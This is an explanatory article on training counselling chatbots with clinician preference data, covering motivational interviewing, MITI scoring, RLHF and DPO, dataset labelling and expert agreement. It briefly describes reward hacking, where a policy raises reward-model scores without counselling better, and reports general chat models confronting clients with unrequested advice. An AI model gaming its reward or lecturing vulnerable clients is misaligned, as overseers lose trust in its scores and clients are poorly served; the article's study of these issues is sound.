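# Training counselling dialogue on expert preferences: rankings, reward models and what RLHF has achieved

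## Counselling skills and how preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which are better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those. OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3, which continued text, follow instructions. Researchers have since tried it on counselling, where clinicians should compare the answers and judge how the model conducts a conversation.

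Much of this research uses motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual for addiction counsellors, cites an analysis of more than 200 randomised trials that found MI effective for substance use disorders. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, a 2026 study about quitting tobacco, reports that reviews have found MI's effects to be variable and small to moderate. MI is also attractive for training models because its skills have names and definitions, and there is a standard scheme for scoring them.

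### The skills

A client who says "I know I should drink less, but it's the only thing that gets me to sleep" is expressing what counsellors call ambivalence, wanting and not wanting to change at once. The first half is change talk, a statement in favour of change, and the second is sustain talk, a statement in favour of carrying on as before. SAMHSA treats ambivalence as normal for someone thinking about change and warns counsellors not to read it as denial. People who drink too much often know the risks well, so they are unlikely to lack information.

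Counsellors can be tempted to argue for change. Trainers in motivational interviewing (MI) call this the righting reflex and teach counsellors to resist it, because an ambivalent person who hears one side of an argument tends to supply the other. If a counsellor explains why drinking is bad for sleep, the client is likely to respond with reasons to drink and may spend the session rehearsing them.

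Instead, the counsellor mostly reflects. A reflection is a statement that gives back something of what the client has said. A simple reflection adds little or nothing ("You drink to get to sleep"), while a complex reflection adds what the client seems to mean or feel. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, give the example of a client raging about a family member's third speeding ticket. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one. SAMHSA teaches complex reflections as guesses. The counsellor forms a hypothesis about the client's meaning, offers it, and watches whether the client takes it up or corrects it. Because a reflection is a statement, "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" counts as a complex reflection, but starting it with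 "Are you" makes it a question. For ambivalence, counsellors can use a double-sided reflection, which puts the sustain talk first and the change talk second and joins them with "and".

An open question is one the client cannot answer with yes, no or a single fact. "What worries you about the drinking?" is open, while "How many drinks do you have a night?" is closed. SAMHSA also counts "Tell me about..." as open, although it is grammatically a statement. SAMHSA advises counsellors to follow each open question with two or more reflections.

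### How the MITI code scores a session

Trained coders use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code to judge whether a session is good MI. Version 4.2.1 dates from 2015. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 article on MI for vets, still lists it as the latest version and the most widely used standard.

Before starting, the coder notes the change that the session is about (here, drinking less) and then listens to a random 20-minute stretch of the recording. Part of the job is to give four overall marks from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down: for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. The rest is tallying. The coder counts reflections, questions, affirmations, pieces of advice and so on as they occur, whatever their quality. Some rules keep the tally conservative. An uninterrupted stretch of counsellor speech earns at most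 one reflection and one question, however many it contains, and a coder who cannot decide between simple and complex puts down simple. Four summary scores then have suggested thresholds:

| Score | How coders compute it | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | mean of partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | mean of cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | complex reflections ÷ all reflections | 40% | 50% |
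| Reflections to questions | all reflections ÷ all questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

If a counsellor makes 12 simple and 8 complex reflections and asks 10 questions, 40% of the reflections are complex, which is rated fair, and the ratio of reflections to questions is 2:1, which is rated good. These thresholds rest on expert opinion. In their manual, Moyers and colleagues warn that the thresholds lack validity data, but they also judge the evidence good enough to keep the two thresholds for reflections from earlier versions.

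Coders using the current code no longer separate open from closed questions. They did under version 3.0, which yielded a percentage of open questions, as in the 2016 study *Proficiency in Motivational Interviewing among Nurses in Child Health Services*. The change matters for training because anyone who wants to know whether a model asks more open questions now has to count them another way.

Another problem is that coders describe a session, whereas someone training a model needs to know which of several replies is best. The usual fix is to treat the categories as a scale. In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) had MI experts score each reply 0 for no reflection, 1 for a simple one and 2 for a complex one. This ranking is probably right on average, but the MITI manual contains a counterexample,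 in which a client is not ready to check their blood sugar every day but could manage once a week. The complex reflection "It's really hard to get that test in every day" counts against the counsellor because it dwells on the sustain talk, while the simple reflection "One change you're considering is checking weekly" counts in the counsellor's favour.

### Four replies to one client

Here are four things a counsellor, or a model, might say to the client who drinks to sleep.

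| Name | Reply |
|---|---|
| The reflection | "Drinking gets you to sleep, and you don't like having to depend on it. What has made you think about cutting down?" |
| The lecture | "Alcohol wrecks your sleep, so you're fooling yourself if you think it helps. Keep this up and you'll damage your liver." |
| The warm reply | "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard. Everyone needs their rest, and you deserve a good night. I'm here whenever you want to talk." |
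| The tips | "Here are some ways to sleep better: keep a regular bedtime, avoid screens for an hour before bed, skip caffeine after lunch and try a breathing exercise." |

A trained counsellor would recognise the reflection as double-sided, with the reason for drinking first and the unease about it last. It is also a complex reflection, because it adds a guess that the client dislikes the dependence. The client never said this and can correct it if it is wrong. The open question that follows is about reasons to cut down, so the client's answer is likely to be change talk.

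The lecture is on topic, and its facts may well be right, but a MITI coder would mark "you're fooling yourself" as Confront, the code for arguing, correcting, shaming or moralising. The coder would mark the liver warning as Persuade, and Moyers and colleagues use an almost identical warning as an example. They class only these two codes as contrary to MI.

The warm reply is the easiest to overrate. It is kind, but it doesn't mention the drinking. Moyers and colleagues strictly distinguish empathy from warmth and sympathy. A high empathy score requires evidence that the counsellor has understood the client's point of view, and this reply would suit almost anyone who had slept badly. General expressions of support receive no code, so a coder would probably find nothing to count in it.

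The tips would probably also be coded as Persuade, because the client did not ask for them and nothing in them leaves the client free to turn them down. A coder who heard them as neutral information would choose Giving Information instead. A preface such as "It's up to you, but..." would move them to Persuade with Permission, which is not a fault. Asking first, with a question such as "Would it help to hear what has worked for other people?", would do the same and also earn credit for seeking collaboration. Permission would not fix the list's other weakness, which is that it treats the problem as insomnia when the client had just brought up the drinking.

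*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) calls these two opposite failures confrontation and capitulation. The lecture is confrontation because it pursues the change and overrides the client. The warm reply keeps the client comfortable but abandons the change, which is capitulation.

### RLHF in three steps

Preference training starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Researchers first ask clinicians to rank four replies to the same client message. The ranking is then split into pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply, such as a reflection chosen over a list of tips. The clinicians repeat this for many other messages.

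The researchers then train a reward model, a separate model that takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number. They adjust it until the replies clinicians chose tend to score higher than the ones clinicians rejected.

In the last step, the model that writes the replies, called the policy, trains on the reward model's scores. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No clinician reads these replies. The reward model is useful because it can score far more text than any panel of clinicians could, but the policy can end up with higher scores without counselling any better, a failure called reward hacking.

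Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each update shifts probability from the rejected reply towards the chosen one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO is much simpler to run. Chen and colleagues used it for their counselling experiments and could fit each training run on a single graphics processor.

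The three steps worked very well in general chat. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied them to GPT-3 with 40 contractors as the judges. The judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. People who had contributed no training data preferred the trained models at about the same rate.

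Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible. It is now one of several training stages, and developers use a different kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers. In Lambert's account, RLHF is now largely used for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. That seems to suit counselling, because the reflection and the tips differ more in manner than in knowledge, and nobody can write a program that checks which of them is correct.

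### Where counselling differs from general chat

A person who types a request into a chatbot usually wants it carried out. Generating text, answering open questions and brainstorming made up about 69% of the prompts on which Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons. One of their sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and a good answer gives five ideas. If a client in an MI session complained of losing enthusiasm for work, offering five ideas would be an example of the righting reflex. A good counselling reply often withholds the advice that a user of a general assistant wants.

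Without counselling training, general chat models seem too ready to confront clients. Chen and colleagues gave client sustain talk to three of these models before any such training and had another language model classify the replies. It classified between 24% and 60% as confrontations, which in this study include directive advice that the client had not agreed to, and only 3% to 8.5% as capitulations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to earlier training that made the models helpful and assertive, which is plausible, but these percentages alone cannot establish the cause.

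The effects of a counselling reply also take time to appear, though some show in the client's next sentence. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, a 2021 study, covered 109 MI sessions with heart patients. The patient's next statement was change talk 76% of the time after a reflection that pointed towards quitting, and sustain talk 58% of the time after one that pointed towards carrying on smoking. Part of this is probably because the patient was already talking that way, since a counsellor can hardly reflect a wish to quit before the patient has hinted at one.

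The effect on clients' behaviour months later matters most, but it is much weaker than the effect on what they say in sessions. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies that linked talk in sessions to later behaviour. More sustain talk went with worse outcomes (r = .19), and a higher share of change talk went with less drinking, drug use or other risky behaviour (r = −.16). A correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. Counsellors who used more MI skills heard more change talk (r = .55) but also more sustain talk (r = .40).

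A clinician ranking four replies on a screen sees none of this and has to guess where each reply would lead. Timing makes this harder, because a reply that is right early in a session could be a mistake later. Moyers and colleagues point out that counsellors who try to soften sustain talk before building any collaboration often fail, so they may need to reflect the client's reasons for drinking early on. For that reason, Moyers and colleagues have coders rate the session as a whole.

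Preference training also depends on whose preferences it uses. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values at large. In general chat this does limited harm, because labeller and user both want the request done well. In counselling, clients and clinicians may want different things. SAMHSA observes that people often go to a professional to get answers, and it warns counsellors against the "expert trap" of having all the answers. The client who cannot sleep might well prefer the tips or the warm reply to a question about cutting down, while a clinician trained in MI would pick the reflection. MI still allows some advice. If the client asks outright what to do, MITI coders treat the counsellor's suggestion as persuasion with permission, which does not count as a departure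 from MI.

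## What an expert ranking is, and who really does the ranking

An expert ranking is a clinician's ordering, from best to worst, of several replies to the same client message or conversation. Five other kinds of data are often mistaken for expert rankings: answers that experts wrote, codes for what a counsellor did, ratings on a rubric, the preferences of clients or other lay people, and machine labels that experts checked. Researchers can turn any of these into preference pairs, which look alike whatever data they came from.

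### From one ranking to six pairs

Suppose a clinician reads the message from the client who drinks to sleep and ranks the four replies from best to worst: the reflection, the warm reply, the tips, the lecture. This gives six pairs, because the clinician prefers each reply to every reply below it. Ranking k replies gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. This saves expert time, because the clinician reads the client's message only once. But all six pairs come from one person's reading of one client, so if the clinician misjudged how ready this client was to talk about drinking, that one mistake could make several of them wrong.

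A ranking also doesn't record how strongly the clinician prefers one reply to another. The clinician may think the reflection far better than any other reply and only slightly prefer the tips to the lecture, but each preference becomes one pair. Allowing ties partly solves this. If the warm reply and the tips tie, five pairs remain and the model learns nothing about the sixth. *Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) let its experts answer "equally good" or "equally bad". Neither answer gives a preference to train on, but a run of "equally bad" answers would be a sign to the developer that the model isn't producing acceptable replies.

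Some researchers forbid ties, which guarantees a label for every pair but makes some labels arbitrary. Two replies can be so close that experts disagree on whether either is better. In an example from *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), one clinical psychology expert called a tie, while another found neither reply fully satisfactory but picked the one that gave the client more control.

Clinicians can also rank the same replies several times, once for each criterion. On whether a reply keeps the drinking in view, the reflection still comes first, but the lecture moves up to second. The warm reply and the tips tie for last because neither mentions drinking. The lecture now ranks above both of them, though it ranked below both overall. Separate rankings keep these differences, but someone then has to decide how much each criterion counts.

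That decision matters a good deal. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained one model on preferences about empathy alone and another on preferences about both empathy and safety. Against the other models in the study, the empathy-only model won 93.6% of comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. The model trained on both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety.

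### Written answers, codes and ratings

Clinicians can help improve a model without ranking its replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Tech Brew (2025) reported that a clinical team at Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, writes custom responses for training. A model can imitate these responses, but they don't indicate which of its own replies is better.

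Researchers can make preference pairs from written answers by assuming that the human's reply is better than a model's. *PRMB* (2026), a test set for reward models in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), takes the original counsellor's reply as the chosen one and a model's as the rejected one. Three licensed CBT practitioners then compared the replies in 200 pairs, with no ties allowed, and preferred the model's reply in 6% to 14% of them, depending on the practitioner. The assumption is mostly safe there, but it would be less safe with better models or less skilled counsellors.

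Behaviour coding, such as MITI coding, records what a counsellor or client did. Chen and colleagues used coded transcripts to find 452 moments when a client had just voiced sustain talk, then assembled candidate replies for each. The good replies were either synthetic or taken from real therapists in high-quality transcripts. For bad replies, they had a language model play a flawed counsellor who confronts the client or gives in, and they also sampled the model they were training. The human annotators used their expertise to label the transcripts but did not rank the candidates. *TherapyGym* (2026) uses a judge model's scores for therapeutic skill and safety as the reward, instead of rankings.

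Ratings are closer to rankings, since anyone can sort replies by score. But when each reply has several scores, the order depends on how researchers combine them. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on human ratings from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. They gave empathy and safety the most weight, as therapists had recommended. The table applies their weights to invented scores that a rater who mistakes warmth for empathy might give two of the four replies.

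| Dimension | Weight | The warm reply | The tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| Relevance | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| Empathy | 0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| Understanding | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal-weight average | | 2.86 | 3.29 |
| Weighted average | | 3.35 | 3.25 |

The tips rank higher if all dimensions count equally, but the warm reply ranks higher under the weights that favour empathy and safety. The rater never compared the two replies and might have disagreed with either ranking.

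There is some evidence from law that it is better to ask experts to compare pieces of work than to score them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored the work against detailed rubrics and also chose between pairs. The order based on their choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores, and choosing took less than half the time. Individual choices matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, so the method relies on collecting many of them. Another limitation is that the prompts set the intended order, and they may have varied the kind of quality that is easiest to see side by side. Some of the advantage probably carries over to counselling, where a good reply is also hard to break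 down into a checklist.

### Who labelled the datasets

A language model did much of the work of building PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs for counselling. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, worked with experts to write seven principles for judging a reply to a client. They gathered 26,483 client messages and collected four replies to each from a pool of 20 models. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. The researchers averaged each reply's scores and kept a pair only if the two averages were at least one point apart, which left 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing. Four replies per message give 158,898 possible pairs, so fewer than a quarter were kept.

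Two therapists compared the replies in 200 pairs, about one pair in every 180, and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. The experts mainly contributed the principles, and GPT-4o ranked the replies by how well they satisfied those principles.

Other teams divide the work in a similar way. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a project on emotional support, used GPT-5-chat to judge replies from the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge. It kept a pair only if the preferred reply was no worse on any measure and better on at least three. *DecoupledESC* (2025) paired human replies from an existing dataset with model replies judged to contain a psychological error, such as a lack of empathy or a premature attempt to change the client's mood. A language model made that judgement under expert guidance.

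Sword Health, a company whose researchers train a counselling model, has the clearest candidate for a large set of clinicians' own preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained their reward model on about 30,000 samples. They describe the preferences as "derived from annotations from clinical psychologists", but don't give the number of psychologists or the procedure. "Derived" could equally refer to rankings, ratings or behaviour codes, and the data is private, so outsiders cannot check. For a later experiment, the team added about 15,000 pairs, which they selected with a judge model and the existing reward model, without new annotations from psychologists.

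Liu and colleagues describe their procedure much more fully, but their model, Eeyore, plays a depressed client so that trainee counsellors can practise. They recruited 10 mental health professionals, including experienced counsellors and senior clinical psychology students. Each professional had at least three chat sessions with the model, with a different client profile each time. At every turn the model offered two replies, and the professional chose the one closer to what a real depressed person with that profile would say. The conversation then continued from that reply.

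This produced 317 judgements. The professionals had a clear preference in 82% of cases, and called the replies equally good in 16.1% and equally bad in 1.9%. After removing low-confidence judgements, Liu and colleagues kept 250 for training. These are real expert choices about the model's own replies in live conversation. A team training a counsellor could copy the procedure but not reuse the labels, because a realistic client may be withdrawn and hopeless, which nobody wants from a counsellor.

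Even this small set came after 1,933 machine-made pairs. To produce the worse reply in each pair, Liu and colleagues changed 30% of the details in a client's profile, for example turning a severe symptom into a mild one, and had the model answer from the altered profile. GPT-4o then checked that the original reply fitted the original profile better.

In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated environment for psychiatric encounters, clinicians also choose directly, but between evaluations. A clinician sees five candidate evaluations of the same encounter and picks the one whose rating and reasoning fit best. Candidates with the same score as the pick count as chosen, and the rest count as rejected. The resulting pairs train a model to assess clinical conversations, so they would help a counsellor model only indirectly.

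### Can lay people stand in for clinicians?

Lay preferences are far easier to collect. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) took them from votes on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. They paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15%, requiring a gap of at least 15 points, and added pairs that ranked popular human comments above their own model's replies. This gave 4,390 pairs. Crowdworkers then rated 840 replies for readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. The reply with the higher average became the chosen one, which gave 675 more pairs after ties were removed. Kim and colleagues wanted a writing assistant for members of such forums, so the community's approval is a reasonable target. It is a weaker guide to counselling, since votes reflect what readers liked, and those readers may not be the person in crisis.

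Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people with recent experience of a mental health disorder, and 62.7% ranked empathy as the quality they valued most in a therapist. GPT-5, rather than the people surveyed, then ranked the replies used for training, playing patients whose profiles came from the questionnaires. For each of 2,379 help-seeking posts, 50 of these simulated patients ranked five replies on every criterion. A reply earned 10 points for each first place and lost 10 for each last place, and the replies with the highest and lowest totals formed a pair. These are machine labels based on patients' stated values, and the real patients might have ranked the replies differently.

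In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people notice what clinically trained raters notice. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, some venting and some asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. They measured how far each reply soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's view of what had gone wrong and who was to blame. A reply that told a drinker "Of course you drink, nothing else works for you" would both soothe and endorse.

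Two language models scored the replies. Replies in both the friend and therapist roles were more soothing than the default replies. The friend replies endorsed the user's view of events more than the default (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed it slightly less (0.08). The therapist replies endorsed it less (0.10) and reframed it more (0.22).

Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Together, 94 American adults recruited online judged the same 60 and 30 more, using a simplified version of the coding scheme. Each adult read one post and its three replies without knowing which role had produced which. By majority vote, the adults caught 86% of the soothing that both trained raters had marked, 67% of the reframing and 60% of the endorsement, even though they were looking for endorsement. They rated the friend and the therapist about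 equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They named the right role 48% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

Training on preferences based on such ratings would do little to make a model answer like the therapist rather than the friend. That is a problem for anyone who wants to replace clinicians with crowdworkers, but the study does not show that clinicians would have ranked the replies differently, because Chi and colleagues never asked the trained raters which reply they preferred. Endorsement can also be right, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly. The 60% figure comes from 18 of 30 instances (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), and the trained raters agreed with each other least about endorsement. The lay raters were also reading strangers' posts, and people might judge replies to their own distress differently.

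On all three behaviours, the two language models' scores were closer to the trained raters' average than the lay raters' scores were. This counts in favour of machine labels, at least when a language model has a detailed scheme to follow and the alternative is untrained people.

### Machine labels and easy pairs

Much of what looks like expert preference data was judged by a language model, using principles that experts helped to write. The table lists who judged the material in each training set.

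| Source | Who judged | What the data trains |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | a counsellor |
| *ESCRAG-R1* | GPT-5-chat | an emotional-support model |
| *DecoupledESC* | a language model with expert guidance | an emotional-support model |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues | GPT-5 playing patients | a counsellor |
| Kim and colleagues | Reddit voters and crowdworkers | a writing assistant for peer support |
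| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, then 10 professionals | a simulated client |
| *MentalHospital* | clinicians | an evaluator of clinical encounters |
| Baldo and colleagues | clinical psychologists, by an unstated procedure | a counsellor |

Only Sword Health's set seems to combine clinicians' judgements with the aim of training a counsellor.

Cost is the obvious reason. Zhang and colleagues paid their two therapists $1,500 each, at about $60 an hour. If the fee covered only the check, each therapist spent 25 hours on 200 pairs, or seven and a half minutes a pair. At that pace, one therapist would need about 4,600 hours and $275,000 to label the whole dataset. Full rankings would cost less, since one ranking of four replies yields six pairs, but the total would still be large for a university team. Licensed therapists can cost much more. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a study of therapy notes, each expert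 evaluation of a note cost $190, and the total of $38,800 limited the study to 50 conversations.

The therapists' agreement with GPT-4o on PsyCoPref is reasonable evidence for the labels, but the one-point rule had already removed the close pairs. Suppose GPT-4o gave the reflection an average of 4.6, the warm reply 3.4, the tips 3.1 and the lecture 2.0. The rule would keep five of the six pairs and drop the warm reply against the tips, which is the pair a clinician would have to think about. Leaving out close pairs makes sense for training, because their labels are more likely to be wrong, but a check on the remaining pairs cannot show how well GPT-4o handles the difficult ones. *ESCRAG-R1* also filters out close pairs, using its own rule, and Beikzadeh and colleagues keep only the best and worst of five replies.

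Pairs that are hard to rank become more common as a model improves. Liu and colleagues found that two replies from their partly trained model were usually both good or only slightly flawed, so they had to alter the profiles to get a clear contrast. Their final evaluation suggests that a machine judge can miss differences that experts see. Fifteen professionals and students rated Eeyore above two rival client simulators on every measure, though not all the differences were statistically significant. An automatic interviewer gave all three high and very similar marks.

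A judge that always makes the same choice can also have a high agreement rate. When Beikzadeh and colleagues compared GPT-5's overall preferences with those of clinicians, the two agreed on 70.3% of the questions without ties. But GPT-5 picked the trained model over the untrained one every time, so a rule of always choosing the trained model would have scored the same.

*PRMB* partly avoids the problem of easy pairs because it discards trivially poor replies, and its practitioners still agreed with most of the labels. However, every pair compares a human counsellor's reply with a model's, whereas training a model requires feedback on the difference between two of its own replies.

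Experts can also correct machine labels one by one. In *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024), GPT-4 drafted feedback on more than 400 support conversations, and two practitioners, each with over 10 years' experience, revised it. Experts preferred the revised drafts to feedback that experts had written without GPT-4 61.1% of the time, and had no strong preference another 19.7% of the time. With this method an expert reviews every label, but may miss problems that are absent from GPT-4's draft.

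A cheaper option is to have experts judge only the cases that are hard for a model to judge. *MentalHospital*, for example, sends clinicians only the encounters on which its evaluator has low confidence. In counselling, a language model could sort reflections from lectures, and therapists could choose between two plausible reflections.

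## How far experts agree

If two clinicians would rank the same replies differently, a model trained on one clinician's rankings learns that clinician's tastes along with good counselling. Researchers can check for this by having several experts judge the same replies. In counselling studies, published agreement ranges from barely better than chance to strong, and much of the variation comes from what the experts judged and how the researchers measured agreement.

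### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to understand, but raters can reach a high percentage partly by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the agreement that two raters reach and c is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

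Suppose two therapists agree on 87% of items. If each uses two labels equally often, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. If each labels 90% of the items "safe", chance would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.05 / 0.18 = 0.28. Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for three or more raters.

In their basic form, these kappas treat a 4 against a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so researchers often use other measures for scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor and one of 0.75 or more excellent. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' disagreement to the disagreement that randomly shuffling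 their scores would produce. It works for any number of raters and for both labels and scores. Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. A negative alpha means the raters disagree more than shuffled scores would.

Both alpha and the most common version of the ICC count a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose one clinician gives the reflection 5, the warm reply and the tips 4 each, and the lecture 3. A stricter colleague gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both put the replies in the same order, but their ICC is 0.25 and their alpha is −0.17. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences and would be 1 here. It is more useful for preference training, because preference pairs depend only on the order.

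### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found very little agreement among three certified psychiatrists who rated AI replies. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and continued drinking or drug use. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

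| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
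| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is poor. Psychiatrists also sometimes disagree about patients they meet in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

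The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. On both topics, their scores were on average 0.60 points from the group's mean, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022) but small on a five-point scale.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that avoided harm. Psychiatrist B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, C gave a reply high marks for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came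 from an AI, not a professional.

Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pass itself off as therapy, and gave 170 replies a 4. C gave 163 of those a 2.

The interviews explain the boundary scores well, but they are weaker evidence about the other factors because only one psychiatrist held each outlook. In the rubric that Jafari and colleagues publish, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet they read C's high scores as a sign that C saw more harm in the replies, which would fit a generally demanding rater. If the psychiatrists followed that rubric, C was the most demanding about empathy and boundaries and the least worried about harm.

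### How much of this is strictness?

If C differed from A only in having higher standards, their disagreement would disappear once each of them ranked the replies. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much would actually disappear, given an assumption about how much each psychiatrist's scores varied from reply to reply. A standard deviation of 0.7 is reasonable, because A's scores for boundaries imply about that value.

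On that assumption, constant differences in how strictly the psychiatrists scored account for about 63% of the variation in scores for boundaries, and removing them would raise the ICC from 0.09 to about 0.23. The ICC would rise from 0.20 to about 0.37 for empathy, but only from 0.30 to 0.32 for active listening, where the three psychiatrists' averages were already close. All eight factors would still be below 0.40. If the psychiatrists' scores varied less than assumed, the corrected figures would be higher, and empathy could pass 0.40. Strictness therefore probably explains most of the disagreement about boundaries and a good part of that about empathy, but not much of the rest.

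However, ranking wouldn't make psychiatrist C's judgements about boundaries very informative, because C gave 92% of replies the same score and so has no preference between most pairs of them.

Jafari and colleagues have released the ratings, so anyone could calculate an exact answer by turning each psychiatrist's scores into 90 rankings of four replies and counting how often two psychiatrists put a pair in the same order. No one seems to have published such a reanalysis yet. The result could be worse than the rough estimate suggests, because some of the psychiatrists' agreement may be about which messages drew poor replies from every model, which doesn't help to rank replies to the same message.

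### Why other studies find more agreement, or less

The two therapists who checked PsyCoPref chose the same reply in 174 of 200 pairs (87%). If the better reply was equally likely to come first or second, their kappa was 0.74, far higher than any the psychiatrists reached.

Zhang and colleagues had already filtered out the close pairs, which probably explains much of the difference. Two clinicians might both rank the reflection first and the lecture last, but disagree about whether the warm reply is better than the tips. They would agree on five of the six pairs. Filtering out the close pair would raise their agreement to 100%, even though they still disagree about the only pair that was hard to judge.

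The therapists also usually disagreed with each other when at least one of them rejected GPT-4o's label. One therapist matched the label on 184 pairs and the other on 170. If both always chose a reply, they both rejected the label on 10 pairs, and only one of them rejected it on another 26.

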